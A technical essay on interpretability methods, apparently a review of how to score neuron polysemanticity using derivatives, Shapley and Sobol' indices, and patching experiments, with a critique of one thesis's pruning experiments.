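Suppose that f3 = ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1) and that an observed neuron computes f1 + f3. The partial derivative with respect to f1 holds f3 fixed and is always 1. The total derivative lets f3 follow:

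dn/df1 = ∂n/∂f1 + (∂n/∂f3) × (∂f3/∂f1).

*Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) uses this formula for a climate model in which two inputs, sea surface temperature and day of the year, depend on each other. For the neuron f1 + f3, the choice of derivative changes the score:

| Features that can change freely | Where | Effects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, f2 and f3 | Everywhere | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
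| f1 and f2 | f1 + f2 below 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| f1 and f2 | f1 + f2 above 1 | (2, 1) | 1.5 |

A clear advantage of partial derivatives is that a conjunction in the feature model can count as a single feature. For example, a neuron that computes only f3 has the partial derivatives (0, 0, 1) and a score of 1. Its total derivatives are (1, 1) wherever it is active, which gives a score of 2.

However, two neurons can have different partial derivatives even if their activations are the same on every possible example. For example, a neuron that computes f1 + ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1) has the same activation as one that computes f1 + f3 at every feature point that obeys the feature model. The first neuron's partial derivatives are (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, 0), so it scores 1 or 1.5, while the second scores 2. Their total derivatives are identical.

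To compute a total derivative, we need to know which features depend on which others. In the feature model, earlier layers determine later ones. When no such model is available, the climate paper suggests training a regressor to estimate how the day of the year changes with sea temperature. Warming the sea doesn't change the date, so this derivative describes a statistical prediction rather than a causal effect.

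### Feature points that can't occur

The on/off response to f3 compares the feature points (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The second is impossible, because f3 can be 1 only when f1 and f2 are both 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) discusses a similar case, a model trained on two features and their product. Changing only the product produces an example unlike any in the training data, and the model's behaviour on it may have little to do with what it learned.

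Impossible feature points can distort the score a lot. Adding the term 10·|f3 − ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1)| to the neuron f1 + f3 doesn't change its output at any possible feature point, but it raises the on/off response to f3 from 1 to 11 and lowers the score from 2 to 1.09. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this term, but nothing about training prevents something similar. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who deliberately built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently at the artificial points an explanation method uses, so that the method's explanations make them look fair.

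Whether Plettscher's measurements have this problem depends on which values the encoder receives, and the thesis is unclear about this. Plettscher draws the feature values without regard to the layers, so the feature model's hidden neurons can match them only approximately. Plettscher describes the encoder as receiving the drawn values in one passage and the hidden neurons' actual values in another.

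If the encoder receives the drawn values, any combination of features can occur, so partial derivatives with all features free to vary are appropriate. The point with one feature at 1 and the rest at 0 is possible but very rare, because few examples have only one feature present, and that feature is almost never at full strength. The labels are a bigger worry because they come from the values the hidden neurons take, so in a layered feature model they can belong to a noticeably different feature point from the one the encoder receives.

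If the encoder receives the values that the hidden neurons take, the layered experiments never contain the feature points that the score uses. Even the baseline with all features absent is practically impossible. Plettscher sets each neuron's bias to 0.5 minus half the sum of its incoming weights, which are random numbers between −1 and 1. With 32 features in the first layer, about 62% of the biases in the second layer are positive, and a feature with a positive bias is present when the whole first layer is at 0. The second layer has 24 features, so the chance that none has a positive bias is less than one in a billion. The experiment with a single hidden layer doesn't have this problem, because its features don't depend on each other.

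Including the impossible points is partly defensible, because an encoder that compresses 64 features into 10 numbers can map an impossible feature point close to the inputs of possible ones. The neuron would then receive an input similar to those it was trained on. To test this, one could measure the distance from each endpoint's encoded input to the nearest training input and compare it with the usual distance between training inputs.

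### Correlated features

Features can also be correlated without determining each other. In that case, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes two questions. The interventional question is how the output changes if we force a feature to another value. The conditional question is how the expected output changes when we observe the feature's value. The answers are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

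In the earlier example, the neuron's activation is f1, and a second feature f2 agrees with f1 in 90% of examples. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Forcing f2 from 0 to 1 doesn't change the activation, so the interventional score is 1. Observing that f2 is 1 instead of 0 raises the expected activation from 0.1 to 0.9, so the conditional responses to f1 and f2 are 1 and 0.8, and the conditional score is 1.8.

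Researchers disagree about which question is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing and colleagues recommend intervention in almost all cases because the conditional version conflates association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because intervention evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application, and find that one version works better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

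Intervention fits polysemanticity better because Plettscher's criterion concerns what changes a neuron's activation. The objection about unvisited points barely applies in the example above, where the two features disagree in 10% of examples and all four combinations occur, but it applies fully when one feature determines another. A reasonable rule is therefore to change features separately where the data contain such changes, and to let a feature change with the others when they determine it.

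Another problem with the conditional version is that the score depends on how many times a feature is listed. Kumar and colleagues prove this for Shapley values by adding an exact duplicate of one feature. Suppose a neuron is 1 when two independent features are both present and 0 otherwise, and each feature is present half of the time. For an example with both features, the conditional Shapley values are 3/8 each, and the score is 2. If we list the second feature twice, the values become 5/12, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score falls to 1.8, although the neuron hasn't changed.

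Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues that would avoid this by averaging only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. A feature that earlier features fully determine then gets 0, and the others keep their values. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on prior knowledge of the causes. This objection is weak for a synthetic feature model, because the order of the layers is known by construction.

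### Why variance shares stop adding up

Sobol' indices divide a neuron's variance among independent features. This division fails when features are correlated, because their effects covary and the covariance belongs to no single feature. For example, let f1 and f2 be normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. For the neuron f1 + f2, each first-order index is 0.9, so the two add up to 180% of the variance. Each total index is only 0.1, although with independent features a total index can't be smaller than the first-order index. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that one can still estimate such indices but can't read them as percentages.

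A score computed from the square roots of the total indices may still be usable. For 3f1 + f2, these roots keep the ratio 3 : 1 whatever the correlation, so the score stays at 1.33, while a score computed from the first-order indices would rise to 1.89. With more than two features, though, a feature's total index also shrinks when the other features predict it well. In the extreme case f3 = (f1 + f2)/2, any two features determine the third, so all total indices are 0 for every neuron.

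Most of the repairs that Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, survey fall into four groups:

- Treat correlated features as one group and compute an index for the group. This is sound, but doesn't say which feature in the group matters.
- Compute separate indices with and without the part of a feature's effect that comes from its dependence on others. In the example with f1 + f2, the first-order index of 0.9 includes this part and the total index of 0.1 excludes it.
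- Generalise the decomposition itself, so that each interaction term only has to be uncorrelated with the terms for subsets of its features. The resulting indices can be negative.
- Use Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley formula to the share of variance that each set of features explains. They are never negative and add up to 1.

The generalised decomposition needs a condition on how strongly the features depend on each other. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires the joint probability density to stay above some fixed fraction of the density the features would have if they were independent. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, replace this with milder assumptions and still prove that the decomposition is unique. But one of their assumptions implies that no set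 of features can be a function of a different set, unless one set contains the other. The example f3 = ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1) violates this, and so do Plettscher's layered features if the encoder receives the hidden neurons' values.

The decomposition is also hard to compute. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls this an open problem for dependent inputs, because closed formulas exist only for independent ones. It estimates the terms from ensembles of decision trees.

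Shapley effects don't need these assumptions, but they split credit between dependent features, which can inflate a polysemanticity score. Iooss and Prieur note that two inputs get the same value if each determines the other. So if f2 is an exact copy of f1, a neuron that computes f1 gets 1/2 for each feature and a score of 2.

A layered feature model allows a simpler solution than any of these. If the first-layer features are independent, we can compute ordinary Sobol' indices for those features alone and let them determine the later layers. The drawback, as with total derivatives, is that a neuron that detects a single second-layer feature will look polysemantic.

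### The unit of a feature

Even with independent features and a linear neuron, the score depends on the units used to measure the features. The neuron 2f1 + f2 + 3f3 has the gradient (2, 1, 3) and a score of 2. If we double the unit of the third feature, every value of f3 halves, the neuron's derivative with respect to f3 doubles to 6, and the score becomes 9/6 = 1.5. We could give this neuron any score above 1 and up to 3 by choosing a separate unit for each feature.

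Plettscher's rule that features run from 0 to 1 prevents this only if "fully present" has a clear meaning. It does for a white pixel, but for a circle in the image, somebody has to decide whether full strength means a perfect circle, a large one or a dark one.

Curved relabellings cause more trouble. Suppose we record the third feature as g = f3². This preserves the order of the values and the endpoints 0 and 1, but the neuron is now 2f1 + f2 + 3√g. Its derivative with respect to g is 3/(2f3), which varies from point to point.

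| Third feature recorded as | Derivative | Local score |
|---|---|---|
| f3 | 3 | 2 |
| f3/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2f3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| f3², at f3 = 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| f3², at f3 = 1/4 | 6 | 1.5 |

Whether a neuron is linear therefore depends on how we record the features. Averaging the derivative doesn't help, because it grows without limit as f3 approaches 0. If f3 is uniform, the derivative's mean is infinite, so its average over a sample doesn't converge as the sample grows. Whether a neuron is additive doesn't depend on the scale used for each feature, since relabelling a single feature changes only the shape of that feature's own curve.

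On/off responses do not change under any relabelling that keeps 0 and 1 the same. For the neuron above, they are 2, 1 and 3 whether we record f3 or its square. Sobol' indices do not change under any one-to-one relabelling of single features, because they depend only on which examples share a feature value.

The drawback of this robustness is that the score depends on the features' distribution instead of the unit. Let f1 be present in half of the examples and f2 in a tenth, both at full strength when present. The neuron f1 + f2 has on/off responses of 1 and 1, which give a score of 2. The square roots of its total indices are in the ratio 5 : 3, which gives a score of 1.6, and this score would change if f2 became more common. The score of 2 better describes how the neuron is built, while 1.6 better describes what makes its activation vary in the data.

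Derivatives can be made independent of the scale too. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) limits a feature's effect on the output's entropy by the sum

H(fi) + E[ln |∂n/∂fi|],

where H(fi) is the differential entropy of the feature. Doubling the unit lowers the first term by ln 2 and raises the second by the same amount. The two terms also compensate for each other under smooth one-to-one relabellings such as f3². With uniform features, the exponentials of these sums for the linear neuron are 2, 1 and 3, so the score is 2 on every such scale.

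This doesn't work for Plettscher's networks. The logarithm of a zero derivative is minus infinity, so a ReLU neuron that is inactive at even a small share of the feature points gets an average of minus infinity for every feature. Sparse features are often exactly 0, so their differential entropy isn't finite either.

### Features that need more than one number

So far, each feature has been a single number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features in language models that seem to need at least two. When they plotted the activations for the days of the week in the two directions with the most variation, the days formed a circle, and so did the months. They also tested models on tasks such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 prompts for weekdays and 144 for months, and found evidence that some models use the circles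 to compute the answer. GPT-2 had the circles too but couldn't do the tasks, so the presence of a circle doesn't prove that a model uses it.

A derivative with respect to "the weekday" could mean several things. Let x and y be coordinates in the plane of the circle. The neuron n = x has the gradient (1, 0) and a score of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same neuron has the gradient (0.71, 0.71) and a score of 2. A circle has no preferred axes, so we should treat the two coordinates as one feature and use the length of the gradient in the plane, which is 1 for any rotation. This length still depends on the overall scale of the coordinates.

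The other natural choice is the derivative along the circle. With x = cos θ, the derivative is −sin θ, which is 0 where the neuron is most active and largest in magnitude a quarter turn away. It makes sense only if the positions between neighbouring days correspond to something.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three language models and report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week, then moved the activation around the ring in equal steps, early in the network, and recorded the effect on the output. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

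They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the ring. The time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees along the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same length outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days mostly pulled the activation towards the centre along one day's radius.

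In ordinary web text, the activations for a single day had a scatter of 0.65 of the ring's radius. Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained, and the scatter within a day fell to 0.23 of the radius.

These results suggest that the derivative along the circle is taken at feature points that don't occur. Gupta and colleagues caution that part of the staircase comes from the model's tendency to predict the names of weekdays, and that low sensitivity isn't a proven sign that an activation is typical. They also note that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous feature such as colour might behave differently. Moving around the ring late in the network gave a smoother response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found earlier.

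If the day of the week is seven separate states, there are two ways to score a neuron. We could count seven features, of which only one is normally present. A neuron that responds equally to Saturday and Sunday then scores 2, although most people would say it detects the weekend. Or we could count the day of the week as one feature with seven values and record how much the neuron's activation varies among them. The weekend neuron then scores 1, but so does a neuron that responds to Tuesday and Saturday, which have little in common.

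## How far local gradients mislead in trained networks

Even after we settle the feature points and units, a local gradient describes only small changes around one feature point. It can predict larger changes badly, as it does for the max, AND and V neurons, but we chose those neurons because gradients fail on them. Trained networks might be close enough to linear that the problem matters little.

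The best evidence comes from language models, where researchers have compared gradient estimates with the effects of actual interventions. These experiments measure how an internal component, such as a neuron, affects the model's output, while a polysemanticity score depends on how features affect a neuron. They are still relevant because in both cases we use a derivative at one point to predict a finite change across several nonlinear layers.

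### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation and rerunning the model. For example, we run a model on "The teacher" and on "The teachers" and record the component's activation in each run, a and a′. We then run the model on "The teacher" again, but replace a with a′ and recompute all later layers. If M(x) is a number computed from the output when the component's activation is x, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", the component's effect is M(a′) − M(a).

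Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the gradient of M at a:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

One method is like measuring an on/off response and the other is like taking a local derivative, except that the component moves between two values that occur on real prompts rather than being switched on or off.

Attribution patching is popular because it requires little computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Activation patching needs a separate run for each activation, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

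### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two main reasons it misses important components.

Saturation is one reason local gradients mislead. An attention head, the part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens, gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares of attention. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 6, the higher-scoring token gets 99.75% of the attention. If patching lowers the difference to 0, this share falls to 50%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 1.5 percentage points. Recomputing the attention shares exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, corrects this.

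The other is cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output can be nearly cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% gives a total of 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

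Both remedies revealed components that plain attribution patching had missed. Even without these remedies, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the gradient-free alternatives tested. It worked only somewhat less well on a random pair of prompts than on pairs chosen to isolate one behaviour. Cancellation mattered less in averages over many prompts, because it tends to depend on the particular pair.

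However, they evaluated only how well the estimates rank components, and they say they have no evidence on how closely the sizes match. A sum-to-maximum score also depends on the sizes. For example, the gradients (3, 2, 1) and (3, 0.2, 0.1) rank the features identically, but their scores are 2 and 1.1.

### Integrated gradients in circuit research

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream (the residual stream is the running sum of layer outputs that each layer reads from and adds to). Integrated gradients with ten steps were significantly more accurate there, so they used them for their main experiments.

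Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, looked for circuits, small parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour on a task. They estimated the effect of each of the 32,491 connections between components of GPT-2 Small, using either one gradient or gradients at five blends of two prompts.

Integrated gradients gave circuits at least as good as those from plain gradients on all six tasks, and sometimes much better. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits from plain gradients didn't reproduce the behaviour at all until they had 1,000 connections. On the task of naming a word's category, circuits from a version of integrated gradients reproduced the full behaviour with 2,000 connections, while those from plain gradients reproduced about half of it.

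Hanna and colleagues found that integrated gradients did not consistently reduce the error in the estimated effects. The correlation with activation patching improved on every task and was always above 0.8. The correlation may be more relevant to a sum-to-maximum score, because multiplying all the estimates by the same factor increases the error but leaves both the correlation and the score unchanged.

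We can also expect some error because blending the two prompts changes all components together, while activation patching changes one component and leaves the others at their original values unless they depend on it. Integrated gradients with all features moving together differs in the same way from Plettscher's version, which moves a single feature.

### Measured errors in larger models

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide the sizes that the earlier work left out. They compared attribution patching with activation patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They also tested a correction that adds half the second derivative along the change:

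M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. The correction takes one additional backward pass. The table shows the median relative error, with ranges across models.

| Component | Gradient estimate | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
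| Residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |

The gradient is therefore a good estimate for the typical attention head, but medians include many components that hardly matter. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task.

One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.77 but an estimated effect of 0.17. It ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by estimated effect. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

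Correcting in several steps along the path helps more. On a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object, five steps lowered the error for the five most important heads from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients with ten steps did about as well in GPT-2.

On factual questions, neither method helped much. In Pythia-410M, for example, the error fell only from 69% to 64% with either.

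Zhang and Wang point out that when only one component moves, integrated gradients with enough steps must converge to its exact patching effect. Yet on the task with two people, the method's error in Pythia-410M rose from 17.3% with ten steps to 18.5% with 35. The response might change in a stretch too narrow for 35 steps to capture. If not, part of the measured error has another cause, such as a mismatch between the gradient calculation and the intervention. The error that integrated gradients removes is therefore better evidence of curvature than the error that remains.

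### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the part of the network after the patched component. In their measurements, the second derivative along the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with only the activation function's second derivative produced errors above 750%.

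The activation function still seems to matter a lot in their own results for neurons. The median error falls from about 34% to about 5% when they patch a neuron just after its activation function instead of just before, although the rest of the network is the same. Kramár and colleagues also patched neurons after the activation function, because doing so makes the effect on the output more linear.

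A polysemanticity score concerns the reverse direction, how features act on the neuron, so the more linear quantity is the sum that enters the activation function. For the AND neuron, this sum is f1 + f2 − 1, whose gradient is (1, 1) at every feature point. Scoring the sum would remove the effect of the neuron's own gate, but not of the gates in earlier layers. The score would also count features that change the sum only while the neuron is inactive.

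The second-derivative correction wouldn't help with Plettscher's networks because it assumes a smooth function, and the second derivative of a ReLU network is 0 wherever it exists. An estimate would have to include gradients from other points on the path, or we can measure the function's values at the endpoints.

### Flat regions and sharp changes

Attribution patching compares two endpoints. Other experiments move an activation gradually and record how the model responds along the way.

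*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions in which small changes to an activation hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes sharply. The regions become more defined with training and model size, and activations from similar prompts tend to share a region. The regions also appear to be much larger than the polytopes of Black and colleagues, which implies that many gates can switch with little effect on the output.

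*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) adds vectors of length up to 101 to activations before layer 6, where two real activations are about 82 apart on average. A change this large is comparable to replacing the whole activation with one from a different text.

The flat parts, called activation plateaus, don't extend equally far in all directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures them by rotating an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the response in a later layer exceeds a threshold. The paper uses differences between randomly paired activations as a control for directions that represent a concept. It also cites an earlier finding by Shinkle and Heimersheim that plateaus become more pronounced the further the measured layer is from the changed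 layer.

If a plateau reduced all of a neuron's derivatives by the same factor, the sum-to-maximum score wouldn't change. The dependence on direction is what makes plateaus a problem. Suppose a neuron responds to one feature in a steep step and to another in a straight line:

n = 1/(1 + e^(−20(f1 − 1/2))) + f2.

With both features absent, the gradient is about (0.0009, 1) and the score is 1.001. At f1 = 1/2, the gradient is (5, 1) and the score is 1.2. But switching on either feature raises the activation by about 1, so the score from on/off responses is 2. The average gradient along each feature's path also gives 2, unlike a local gradient taken in the middle of the step or on the plateau.

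Switching on one feature by hand can produce an activation that the model would never produce itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) proposes a test for this based on plateau width. It moves real, synthetic and random activations towards another activation and counts the steps until layer 11 has shifted by a distance of 20, with more steps indicating a wider plateau.

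*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that real activations lie in separate basins, which are regions that later layers pull nearby activations towards. These basins distinguish real activations from synthetic ones with a similar distribution. Pushing activations along a direction that represents a concept moves them from one basin to another. Choosing the strength of each push so that the activation crosses into another basin worked better than a fixed strength for making a model switch languages.

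These findings support measuring finite changes, but they also add to the case against endpoints that never occur in the data.

### Why parameter decomposition moved to ablation

Parameter decomposition aims to split a network's weights into components so that only a few are needed for any one input. Finding such a decomposition requires estimating how much each component matters.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) took these estimates from gradients and often had to tune their method extensively before it found the right components in toy models. They suggest that gradients may be partly to blame, because they become unreliable when, for example, attention is saturated. They mention integrated gradients and masks learned for each input as alternatives. They also suspect that interference between features contributed to the problem in their smallest models,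 and had fewer tuning problems with larger toy models.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced gradient attributions with a definition based on ablation, which means scaling a component down or removing it. A component is unimportant for an input to the extent that one can ablate it without changing the output. If g is its importance, between 0 and 1, and r is a random number between 0 and 1, the method multiplies the component by

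g + (1 − g)r.

A component with importance 1 stays unchanged. One with importance 0 can take any strength from absent to full, and the output should stay the same for every combination of these strengths.

Similarly, testing features at intermediate strengths reveals effects that comparing only the endpoints misses, such as the V neuron's response to f1.

Redundant features are harder to handle. At the feature point (1, 1), the max neuron's activation stays at 1 if we remove either feature alone, but not if we remove both. Importances of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy the definition, so a method that minimizes the number of important features would choose one of them arbitrarily. An ablation-based score avoids the gradient's errors but still needs a rule for breaking such ties.

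*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) keeps the ablation-based definition in a successor method called VPD. An eight-layer Transformer predicts the importance of each component at each position in the text. Training then ablates the components and pushes the ablated model's output towards the original's. Wrong predictions therefore have a measurable effect, whereas errors in gradient attributions can go unnoticed.

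This is a good reason to prefer ablation, but it is weaker evidence about the size of gradient errors than the patching experiments provide. Braun and colleagues named the gradient as only one possible cause of their difficulties, and a successful replacement doesn't tell us how much of the improvement came from that change.

### Does this contradict near-linearity in sparse features?

Farnik and colleagues found that 88% of the curves relating individual input and output features of an MLP layer were linear, even for large changes. This does not necessarily contradict the plateaus and errors of more than 40%, because the experiments differ in what they change and where they measure the response.

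| Experiment | What changes | Where the response is measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnik and colleagues | One sparse feature | Output of the same MLP layer | 88% of curves linear |
| Zhang and Wang, sparse features | One sparse feature | Model output | Correlation of at least 0.9996 |
| Zhang and Wang, residual stream | The whole activation | Model output | Median error of 42–45% |
| Janiak and colleagues | The whole activation | Model output | Flat regions with sharp boundaries |

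The sparse-feature experiment by Zhang and Wang is the most useful link between these results because the effects pass through several layers. They decomposed GPT-2 Small's residual stream at layers 5 and 9 into autoencoder features. They then compared gradient estimates with activation patching for about 2,500 features per layer on the task with two people, and found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996.

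So near-linearity isn't limited to a single MLP layer. Still, a few features with large effects can dominate a correlation, and the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true effect. The average absolute errors were 0.00005 and 0.0007, which are hard to interpret without knowing the size of a typical effect. The result also covers only one task in one small model, and Marks and colleagues found underestimates in early layers.

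The size of the change probably explains much of why gradient estimates are more accurate for single features than for whole activations. One feature usually accounts for only a small part of an activation, so replacing its value is a much smaller change than replacing the whole vector. For small changes to a smooth function's input, the estimated effect grows in proportion to the change and the leading error grows with its square, so halving the change roughly halves the relative error.

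Zhang and Wang's results for different interventions are consistent with this explanation, though they don't isolate the effect of size. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for attention heads was 7% when they changed one token at random, 16% when they took the replacement activation from another prompt, and 18% when they set the activation to 0. In one experiment on Pythia-1B with unusually large changes, the error was 43%, and the correction reduced it only to 34%.

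Both results can also be true if features interact. As with f1f2, the gradient can change when the other features change, even if estimates for single features are accurate.

Farnik and colleagues found that their derivatives varied across tokens. The effect on a polysemanticity score depends mostly on whether the derivatives all rose and fell together, which could leave the score almost unchanged, or varied separately, which could change it noticeably. None of the patching experiments tests which of these happens for the inputs to a single neuron.

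Local gradients are therefore most credible for changes in one sparse feature over a short path, and least credible for large changes in whole activations over many layers. Switching a feature on or off can also be a large change, so when the features are known, it makes sense to compare the gradient directly with the measured on/off responses. The feature with the largest derivative is the best one to check first, because the score divides by that derivative. Suppose the true effects are (2, 1, 3), but the gradient underestimates the third by a factor of 4.4, as it did for the head in GPT-2. The estimated effects are then (2, 1, 0.68), which makes the strongest feature look like the weakest. The score falls only from 2 to 1.84, so a plausible score doesn't guarantee that the gradient has identified the right features.

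## What experiments with known features have shown

When the features are known, researchers can check a polysemanticity score against them. Plettscher used synthetic features to test whether pruning (removing neurons from a trained network) makes the remaining neurons more polysemantic. Pruning was expected to do this because fewer neurons would have to represent the same features. The experiments are also the most direct test of the sum-to-maximum score, because they use it in two linear and four nonlinear settings.

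### Six set-ups

Each experiment has its own feature model with random weights between −1 and 1, two outputs, and 100 examples per feature. In the table, the error is the mean squared error of the trained network before pruning.

| Experiment | Features (per layer of the feature model) | Inputs | Chance that a feature is absent | Hidden neurons of the observed model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
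| Linear 1 | 32 (32) | 10 | 60–80% | 128, 32 | 0.6 |
| Linear 2 | 64 (32, 24, 8) | 10 | 80–90% | 256, 64, 64 | 0.15 |
| Nonlinear 1 | 16 (12, 4) | 5 | 65–75% | 64, 16, 16 | 0.027 |
| Nonlinear 2 | 32 (32) | 10 | 60–80% | 128, 32 | 0.448 |
| Nonlinear 3 | 64 (32, 24, 8) | 10 | 80–90% | 256, 64, 64 | 0.095 |
| Nonlinear 4 | 128 (64, 48, 16) | 10 | 85–95% | 512, 128, 128 | 0.541 |

Plettscher trains the observed model on 70% of the examples for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), then ranks the hidden neurons of all layers together by the average size of their incoming weights and removes the lowest-ranked. Plettscher then retrains the smaller network and measures its average score. A second series of experiments repeats this procedure with dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden neurons at each training step.

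The networks were supposed to predict the labels accurately before pruning, but in Linear 1 they couldn't. By a rough calculation from the random weights, always guessing the average label would give an error of about 0.8, so the network's error of 0.6 means it explains only about a quarter of the variation. More training would hardly help, because ten linear combinations of 32 similar features retain only about a third of the features' variance.

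The networks were also supposed to represent most features. Plettscher's measure of this is the capped sum of each feature's shares, and its averages were between about 0.95 and 0.99. But high values are easy to reach. Linear 1 has 160 hidden neurons, so a feature reaches the cap with an average share of 1/160, a fifth of what it would get if all 32 features had equal shares.

### How the score changed

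| Experiment | During training | After pruning, without dropout | After pruning, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | Fell about 2%; also fell with dropout | No clear change at about 70% | Small fall at 70% |
| Linear 2 | Fell, then rose slightly | Rose over 5% at about 70%, with large swings | Slight fall |
| Nonlinear 1 | Fell with and without dropout | No clear change at the highest ratios | No clear change at the highest ratios |
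| Nonlinear 2 | Rose with and without dropout | Fell about 5% at over 70% | Fell 11% at over 70% |
| Nonlinear 3 | Rose about 6%; fell about 19% with dropout | Lower at high ratios | No trend |
| Nonlinear 4 | Rose, then fell, with and without dropout | Fell at high ratios | Fell at high ratios |

The percentages after pruning are the share of parameters removed. Plettscher concludes that the effect of pruning is inconclusive, though the score tended to fall in some cases. That seems right, and even this tendency is weaker than it looks.

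The thesis mentions no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. Linear 2 gives some idea of the random variation, because the score fell by about 7% when the share of removed parameters went from 16% to 18%. The score is exact in a linear network, so the fall must come from which neurons the pruning removed and how the retraining went, rather than from measurement error. A 5% change in a single run is therefore weak evidence. The 11% fall in Nonlinear 2 is larger, but without repeated runs we don't know how much that network's score normally varies.

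Of the twelve pruning curves, Plettscher counts five as clear trends, and all five fall. If the curves were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen one time in 32. But the five curves come from only three datasets, so one in eight is a fairer figure. Plettscher also leaves the rise in Linear 2 out of the count because that curve fluctuates.

Another difficulty is that pruned networks get an extra round of training. Training alone changed the score by up to 19%, and Plettscher describes no control in which an unpruned network also gets extra training.

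### Why pruning had little to act on in the linear networks

The expectation that pruning raises polysemanticity assumes that the network needs the neurons it loses. A linear network with two outputs needs only two neurons per hidden layer, because it computes two weighted sums of its inputs however many layers it has. If pruning removes neurons evenly from both hidden layers of Linear 1, cutting 70% of the parameters leaves about 62 and 15 neurons, enough that none has to take over another's features.

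Adding neurons can't make these networks monosemantic either. In a linear network, every neuron's gradient is a weighted sum of the ten rows of the encoder's matrix, so at most ten of the 32 features in Linear 1, or of the 64 in Linear 2, can each have a neuron that responds to no other feature. Plettscher made the hidden layers at least as wide as the number of features to see how monosemantic the unpruned network could become, but in the linear experiments the encoder sets that limit.

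### Dropout and two meanings of "fewer features"

Dropout should make networks store features redundantly, since any neuron may be missing at a given training step. Marshall and Kirchner argued that this redundancy increases polysemanticity. Plettscher found that polysemanticity mostly changed in the same direction during training with and without dropout, but in Nonlinear 3 it changed in opposite directions.

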